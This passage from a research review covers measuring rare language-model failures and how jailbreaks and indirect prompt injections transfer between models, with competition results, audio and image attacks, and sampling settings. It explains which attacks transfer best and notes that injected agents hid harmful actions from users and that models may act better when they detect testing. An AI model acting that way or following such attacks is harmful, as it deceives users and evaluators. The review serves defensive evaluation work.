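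These percentages are illustrative, and estimating them for a real campaign is hard. Testers can run the campaign on a reference model known to have the flaw, but Kaur finds that almost no developers report the result. Testers also need to know how often the campaign succeeds against sound systems. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort the estimates. If the target behaves better when it suspects a test and the reference model doesn't, the campaign will seem more sensitive than it is.

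### Measuring rare failures directly

If failures are rare enough, random sampling takes too many samples to be practical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples.

Kim and colleagues experimented on school mathematics problems, where failures were highly concentrated. On one problem template, about 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular number was the fraction 2/7. The researchers therefore sampled more often from the inputs that caused failures, then gave each failure less weight in proportion to how much they had oversampled it. This technique, importance sampling, reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. It depends on finding some failures first, and the researchers excluded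 cases where failures were too rare to detect.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten passes a first threshold of severity, and one in ten of those passes a second, the probability of passing both is 1 in 100. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 queries. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and the estimates changed when they used a different one. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

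### Forecasting from the highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each request in a test comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the closest ones. This can work even if the test contains no failures. Their forecast covers a larger number of requests, whereas Feng and colleagues' covers more tries at the same requests.

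The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 100 has −1.53, and one half has 0.37.
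2. Take the ten highest scores from the m test queries, and estimate what fraction S of all queries would score higher than each. The highest of 1,000 scores gets roughly 1/1,000, the second 2/1,000, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to find Q, the score that only one query in n would exceed.

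The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes such as maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

By definition, a fraction 1/n of queries score above Q, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

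Since log(1/n) = −log n, the solution is

Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The forecast probability for the worst of n queries is then exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper prints the solution as −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign in front of b.

In a made-up example where a = −5 and b = −16.4, the formula with the corrected sign gives a forecast of a 0.13% chance of the behaviour for the worst of 1,000 queries and 7% for the worst of 100,000. With the printed sign, the second figure would be 99.6%. The printed sign is probably a typing error, because forecasts that far off could not have achieved the accuracy the paper reports.

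For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on ordinary queries.

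The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. If the overall figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

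These tests also measured a narrow behaviour. To save computation, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

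A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each query is sent once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of each query's chance of not failing. For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, this is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

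All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets of queries came from one pool. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift or attackers who change their queries in response to the model. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

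### What later studies found

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide a better way to estimate the elicitation probabilities. They sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweight the responses to recover the original model's probabilities. The results were close to those of ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method counts any harmful answer rather than only one fixed sentence. It requires access to the model's weights, and the automated judge's errors carry over into the estimates.

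They also found that an elicitation probability can change greatly with the wording of the query. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. For one query to the open model Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A near-zero estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also near zero for other wordings of the same request.

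Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrased queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split put paraphrases of almost every original query in both sets.

A harder test produced much worse forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts, the true probability at each model's worst deployment size was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.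 However, 44 prompts is a smaller test than any Jones and colleagues used, and a reply that begins with an offensive word is not necessarily harmful.

Forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast results for 50,000, and their forecasts were too high on average for four of the five scores they tried. One likely reason is that some scores approach a ceiling while the fitted line keeps rising. Even when the true tail is exactly straight, fitting ten points in the usual way tends to produce forecasts that are slightly too high. Because forecasts can be wrong in either direction, a developer can't apply a standard correction in one direction.

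The more serious problem is that a test can miss a rare kind of request. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. If prompts are drawn independently, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no strong attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The chance of both happening together is about 82%. The line drawn from the test results then describes only the weaker attacks, and drawing it differently can't supply the missing information.

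Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and lowered the risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. An earlier attempt on those prompts had left the models unable to give usable replies, so Schwarzer and Niekum did not count its apparent improvement. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

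They also tested what happens when the distribution does change between test and deployment. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. Less obvious changes can matter too. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases. If two requests in every n are of a dangerous new kind, the average barely changes, but those requests determine the worst of n. Kaur found that benchmark prompts differ measurably from ordinary traffic, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

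In the first section, c was the limit on how much more common any kind of request is in deployment than in the test. Developers who know c can allow for this difference by forecasting for c × n queries instead of n. With c = 10, they would forecast for ten million queries to cover a deployment of one million. This accounts for gradual changes in who uses a system and how, but not for attackers who choose their inputs.

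## Whether attacks on one model work on another

The forecasts so far concern heavier use of a single model, but testers often have attacks that worked on one model and need to judge another. An attack found on one model, the source, transfers if it also succeeds on a second, the target. Transfer helps attackers because they can experiment on an open model, on their own computers and with as many tries as they like, before sending anything to a closed one.

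### Early claims of universal attacks

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families to find meaningless strings of text that, when added to harmful requests, made the models comply. They then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 test requests.

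| Target | No attack | Best string from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts an attack as successful if any of four strings worked. PaLM 2 also gave eight responses to each string, any one of which could count as a success, so its 66% reflects up to 32 chances per request. Even a single string found on small open models worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacks almost never worked on Claude 2.

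Zou and colleagues suggested that success rates on GPT models may have been high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. But strings optimised on models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a set of other models, which complicates this explanation. They also found that running the search for too long reduced transfer, probably because the strings became too specific to the source models.

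Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search for adversarial strings and tested them on 13 open models. They judged success with a trained classifier instead of keyword matching, and measured how much adding each string to a request raised the success rate. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, some strings worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Strings did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction, although the two models belong to the same family.

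The results depended on the type of safety training. Models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, resisted almost all the transferred strings. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers were much more vulnerable, even if they refused plain requests. One of these, Saferpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to an average of only 2.1% of plain requests across five benchmarks. Refusing plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist attacks developed on other models.

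Some of the strings failed to transfer because they were weak even against the model they were optimised on. When Meade and colleagues ran the search directly on Llama 2 13B, the strings it found raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. They conclude that this search does not reliably find transferable strings, but they don't rule out that such strings exist. They also left closed models out of their main analysis because a provider might have patched a model against known strings or put a filter in front of it.

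### A competition with 13 models

The best recent measurement concerns prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with leading developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attack attempts on 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. A typical target was an assistant reading email or an agent working on a software project.

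Participants wrote text into one place that a real attacker might control, such as a message or a comment in a file. An attack succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they needed, but had only one turn per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. This is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but attackers with more time or skill could do better.

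Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much more vulnerable when successes are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

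To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models and on two additions, Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Kimi K2, for about 39,000 runs. Four of the 15 models could not process images, so the researchers left them out of scenarios that needed images.

### Reading the transfer matrix

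The results form a grid with a row for each source and a column for each target. Each cell gives the percentage of the source's attacks that succeeded on the target. High numbers along a row mean that attacks found on that source work on many targets, while high numbers down a column mean that the target is vulnerable to attacks from many sources. The diagonal shows how often attacks worked again on their own source.

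In these results, attacks often transfer much better between two models in one direction than in the other. Readers can see this by comparing the cell for A's attacks on B with the cell for B's attacks on A.

| Source | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (reruns) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
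| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Opus 4.5 was the most robust model by every measure, and Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable in the reruns. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while those that succeeded against Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough against weaker models.

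The percentages in the top row are based on only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of about 12 to 15 points, and more if attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The 0% in the bottom row may be a single success, rounded down.

Differences between scenarios could explain part of the asymmetry. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios, probably the easier ones, so the 44 attacks that worked on it may have done well on other models partly because those scenarios were easy on every model. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would show how much of the difference is due to the attacks themselves.

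### Why transfer rates look high

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time in the competition and 45% of the time in the reruns. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.5% and 2.5%. The rerun rates were higher because the reruns used only attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model, while the competition rates include all the failed attempts.

Suppose participants make 1,000 attempts on model A, 50 succeed, and 20 of those 50 also succeed on model B. The transfer rate is 40%, but only 2% of the original attempts are known to work on both models. The 40% is relevant to an attacker who already has a list of attacks that work on model A, but it would greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who has just started writing attacks.

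The overall rates also depend on which models the attacks came from. Of the attacks, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5, so the overall rate for each target mostly reflects attacks that had worked on weaker models. An equal number from each source would probably have produced higher rates. The overall rates also include attacks retried on the model they came from. The 2.5% for Opus 4.5 is about 67 successes, and if half of its own 44 attacks worked again, about a third of those successes were not transfers. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks transfer better than independently written ones would.

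Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first succeeded against. This is partly another effect of selection, because an attack needed only one success to be included in the set. An attack that works one time in ten can be included by luck, and it will then fail nine reruns in ten. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, about the same as for several much weaker models.

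These reruns provide a better baseline for transfer than 100%. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines the transfer ratio as

γ = η / α,

where η is the attack's success rate on the target and α is its success rate on the source. If a test includes only attacks that have already succeeded on the source, and uses those first successes to calculate α, then α is 100% and γ can never exceed 1. With the rerun rate as α, an attack that works half the time on both models has a ratio of 1, meaning that nothing was lost in transfer. By this measure, the attacks from Opus 4.5 may work about as well on other models as on Opus 4.5 itself. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, surveys and frameworks that *SoK* compares, only three measured transfer in any form.

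Some attacks worked almost unchanged in many settings. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with very similar wording and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest had 63 attacks, all from one participant, which together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. No single attack necessarily worked in all 21 scenarios. The five groups contained only 117 attacks, a small share of the successes. In contrast, the researchers also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any closed model.

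*SoK* has an index for how narrowly an attack works. If its success rates on N models are α₁ to α_N, the index is

Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)².

An attack that works on only one model scores 1 on the index, and one that works equally well on all N models scores 1/N. The index does not reflect the overall success rate, so an attack that succeeds 1% of the time on every model scores the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

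### Evidence from other studies

An earlier competition on the same platform had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, followed by reruns of 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. Attacks that had beaten robust models again transferred most widely. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, though Meade and colleagues had not found this for the two Llama 2 models.

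Studies of different kinds of attack support the asymmetry. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained automated attackers to jailbreak models over several turns, and those trained against stronger targets transferred better. In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attacks made for OpenAI's o4-mini worked better on Qwen2.5-Max than attacks made for Qwen2.5-Max worked on o4-mini, where the success rate fell to 40% on one set of questions. Attacks transferred well between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1.

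A model's size is a less reliable guide than its robustness to whether attacks will transfer to it. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks from other open models transferred poorly to the largest open model tested, with 120 billion parameters, but transfer did not decline consistently as models grew. It also found high rates of transfer from an open model to leading closed ones. In *JailBound* (2026), by contrast, attacks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 20.8% of the time on average, a much lower rate than on several open models outside the Qwen family.

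Low rates on closed models are hard to interpret because the provider may be running filters around the model. *JailBound* lists filtering, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for its result. Filters are less likely to explain the low rates in the 2026 competition, since Gray Swan asked providers to turn them off.

Defenders can use the transfer of attacks from large models to small ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and ran them on six models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers at noticeably different rates for harmful and ordinary prompts. They therefore built a safeguard that sends each prompt to small models first and checks their answers before the large model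 responds. On two kinds of attack, it missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than a filter that read only the prompt, although the standard deviation was about as large as the average.

### Strong attacks and resistant models

The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models more resistant. If an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds a model's threshold, any attack that beats the most resistant model will beat all the others, but only a few of the attacks that beat the least resistant model will also beat the most resistant one.

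This fits the general shape of the matrix, but a single scale of resistance is too simple, because the order of the models changed between sets of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable by a wide margin in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were both more vulnerable in the reruns.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of an attack's strength in the model's internal state. For each of four open models, they created 10,000 strings of the kind Zou and colleagues had used. They also measured each model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. In all four models, strings that pushed the model's state further away from refusal worked more often on requests other than the one they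 were made for. The similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference to whether a string made for one worked on the other.

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models. Strings from Llama 3.2, which had the stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. The push away from refusal also predicted which Llama strings would work on Qwen, but too few Qwen strings worked on Llama to tell whether this held in the other direction.

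The researchers then changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour strings with a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at two others. This supports a causal link, but the improvement was small and they picked the best setting after seeing the results.

If transfer depends on an attack's strength, attacks that have beaten the most robust models available are the most likely to work on an untested one. How many succeed will still depend on the new model's resistance, which nobody can infer from the attacks.

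### Similar models, similar weaknesses

Some pairs of models share more weaknesses than others, which attack strength alone does not explain. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, proposed that attacks transfer between models that represent inputs in similar ways. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave ten responses to each of 10,329 inputs, which combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests. They measured an attack's strength as the average judge score of the ten responses, and counted the attack as successful if any response scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

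The researchers measured similarity between models on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect it. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. Two models are similar if their lists overlap.

For each pair of models, they then calculated how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. The prediction was always good for pairs of very similar models, but ranged from good to poor for less similar pairs. Its quality was more closely related to similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

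The study has two limits as an explanation of the competition results. It measures whether the same attacks rank highly on both models, not how many succeed, so a target that resists nearly every attack can still score highly. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which hides any difference between them.

One study tested whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer by training three source models to imitate a target model's answers to harmless questions. The training data also included each source's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training. Similarity rose in all three cases, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B. Attacks that were strong on the source then worked more often on the target, whether they came from the existing set of jailbreaks or were newly developed on the retrained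 source.

This is better evidence than a correlation, and it makes Zou and colleagues' suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT more plausible. However, similarity levelled off early in training, and changes in transfer did not closely match changes in similarity. The researchers think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer of each model. Training could also have changed something else that affects transfer, such as which attacks counted as strong on the source.

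If an untested model is very similar to a tested one, there is good reason to expect the same attacks to rank highly on both. Low similarity is weaker evidence that the untested model is safe from those attacks, because strong attacks also transferred between some dissimilar models.

### Safety training and unfamiliar inputs

A rival explanation is that jailbreaks work because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model might learn to refuse harmful requests in ordinary English, for example, but not the same requests in code or in a rare language. On this view, an attack transfers if both models can understand a kind of input that neither model's safety training covered.

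The view fits Meade and colleagues' finding that some models refused plain requests but were vulnerable to strange strings. It also fits Microsoft's experience with small models that were immune to encoded instructions because they could not decode them.

Angell and colleagues argue that gaps in safety training cannot be the only reason attacks transfer, because transfer improved even though their retrained models never saw the target's responses to harmful requests. The experiment shows that transfer can improve without copying the target's safety training, but gaps in safety training and similar representations are compatible explanations. The gaps may explain why an attack works at all, while similar representations make two models likely to have the same gaps.

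Similarity between models and shared gaps in safety training lead to different expectations for some untested models. Suppose a developer takes a known open model and adds extensive new safety training. The copy still represents harmless prompts much as the original does, so if transfer depends on similarity, the old attacks should still rank highly. If it depends on gaps in safety training, the attacks should stop working wherever the new training has filled them. Testers could run the old attacks before and after the training, and compare the kinds of input it covered with those it did not.

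### Attacks on inputs and on internal states

Two studies from 2024 seemed to show that jailbreaks hidden in images did not transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. This was surprising because text jailbreaks often transferred between language models, and researchers had long known that altered images could fool many image classifiers at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that transfer depends on where an attack acts. Attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input, but attacks on a model's internal state usually can't because each model arranges its internal states differently.

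Their mathematical example has two networks that always give the same output. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers and w combines those numbers into an output. The second network rotates the list and adjusts w to compensate. Any change to x therefore affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the list of numbers, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second, where Q represents the rotation.

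If Q is random, the strongest attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, and is as likely to work backwards as forwards. The typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the original, is about

√(2 / (πH)).

With H = 4,096, this is only 1.2%.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images fooled classifiers that had not been used to design those changes, but changes to internal states rarely did. Attacks on the internal states of language models also failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model whose internal states had remained closely aligned. The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their internal attacks on language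 models varied greatly in success between runs.

In the vision-language models studied, an adapter converts each image into the language model's internal format. Adapters do this very differently from model to model, so an image attack behaves more like an attack on internal states than like a text attack. Text attacks developed on two of these models had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others, with some sign of higher rates when the underlying language model was from the same family. Attacking the input therefore makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

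Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported image jailbreaks that transfer well. They attribute the earlier failures to attacks fitted too closely to one source model. Their result means that the 2024 findings were partly due to the limits of the attack methods then available, and that a developer can no longer assume image attacks found on other models will fail on its own.

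### Audio attacks

Audio attacks show a similar contrast between those that depend on the meaning of the words and those that depend on details of the sound. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted text jailbreaks into ordinary synthetic speech. On recent models that handle both text and audio, the spoken versions worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. The spoken versions also transferred between models, even when the attacker could send only audio.

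Chen and colleagues explain this by the way developers train such models to represent speech and text alike. Let d be the KL divergence between the two sets of internal representations, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The probability of an unsafe answer can then differ between speech and text by at most

√(d/2).

If d is 0.02, a text jailbreak that works 80% of the time must work at least 70% of the time as speech. Once d reaches 2, the bound on the gap between the two success rates is 100 percentage points, which is uninformative.

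Attacks that alter the sound signal transfer less well. *GRM* (2026) developed such alterations on each of four audio models and found that most succeeded less often on the other three. Those developed on Qwen2.5-Omni still succeeded about 70% of the time on two other models, but they also made the speech much harder to recognise. These attacks change the input, so the distinction between inputs and internal states does not by itself explain why they transfer poorly. The reason must be that models differ in how they process fine details of sound, as they do with images.

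The same technique can also make attacks more successful on several models, but by different amounts. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested whether a speaker's tone of voice could get a model to comply with a harmful request. Tone of voice raised the success rate to about 16% on GPT-4o, 21% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 40% on SALMONN, compared with 7% or less in control conditions with the same words. A tester could reasonably expect some effect on a fourth model but would have little basis for predicting its size.

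Audio studies are difficult to compare. The review *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that they often use different models, prompts, budgets and definitions of success. It is therefore still unclear which weaknesses are specific to audio and which come from the underlying language model.

### Using old attacks to test a new model

Gemini 3 Pro was not in the 2026 competition, so its reruns test how well old attacks work on a new model. They succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hundreds of attacks still worked, which is useful to a developer that wants to fix the weaknesses they exploit, but using the older model's rate to predict the new model's would have overestimated it by a factor of almost three. The older competition's attacks also worked on two models that its participants never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

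A new model's resistance to old attacks can be misleading. Suppose a tester had only the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL and found that none of them worked on Opus 4.5. If the attacks were independent, the zero-failure formula would put the success rate of similar attacks below 1.1%. That bound could be correct and still be almost no help in predicting the success of stronger attacks, since participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 150 attacks from Sonnet 4.5 would have been a better test, because more than 10% of them succeeded.

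## The same model under different settings

Changing a model's configuration can also make an attack start or stop working on the model it was developed on. Developers usually test a few configurations before release, but customers then choose their own temperatures, write their own system prompts, and run compressed or fine-tuned copies.

### Random seed and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each one after calculating a probability for every possible token. The temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token, and the random seed fixes the random numbers used for the picks. Neither setting changes the model's weights. But the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses, so one different early token can turn a refusal of a borderline request into an answer.

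*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusal, partial compliance and compliance when the temperature and seed vary. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 plain harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. The table gives the share that received more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

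| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These rates would rise with more seeds, because a single different response is enough to count as a flip. Many of the flips involve requests whose harm is debatable. Almost nine in ten of the 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

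At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes the remaining flips to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors and to the judge, whose inconsistency alone explains at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. Other software can reproduce text exactly. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, generated 100 replies twice from each of two small models, always choosing the most probable token, and got identical text every time.

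Flips can become more common without harmful answers becoming more common overall. Larsen's models complied least often at a temperature of 1.0, possibly because some of their answers were no longer coherent. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at six temperatures. For vulnerable models, the rate of unstable decisions reached 53% at a temperature of 1.0, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

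One response per request is therefore adequate at temperature 0 but less so at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the label based on all the samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Jailbreaks can also be inconsistent. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to work more than once. A single refusal therefore doesn't show a developer that a reported jailbreak has been fixed.

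### Reasoning switched on or off

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can turn this off. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) describes the same parameters as producing either a reasoning trace z followed by an answer a, or a alone. With reasoning on, the answer depends on the trace, which could help the model recognise an attack but could also help it work out how to do what the attacker wants.

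In models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it off does not always remove it completely. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that with reasoning off, these models still wrote longer answers than an ordinary chat model and used some of the reflective phrases typical of reasoning. Comparing the two modes may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

Studies of harmful requests and jailbreaks have found different effects of reasoning on safety. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. In *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded more often with reasoning on for almost all the models tested, including closed ones. The closed models faced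 only attacks that had already succeeded on open models, so their results cover only a selected set of attacks.

Results for prompt injection are also mixed. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested two kinds of injection against Qwen-Flash in four simulated workplaces, and reasoning raised the success rate in seven of the eight combinations. Anthropic's tests of its Claude models found smaller differences, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of the company's reports. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the table compares extended with standard thinking.

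| Model and task | More reasoning | Less or none | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash, banking, simpler injection | 66% | 33% | *Automating Agent Hijacking* |
| Qwen-Flash, Slack, stronger injection | 85% | 90% | *Automating Agent Hijacking* |
| Kimi K2, competition attacks | 30% | 35% | Dziemian and colleagues |
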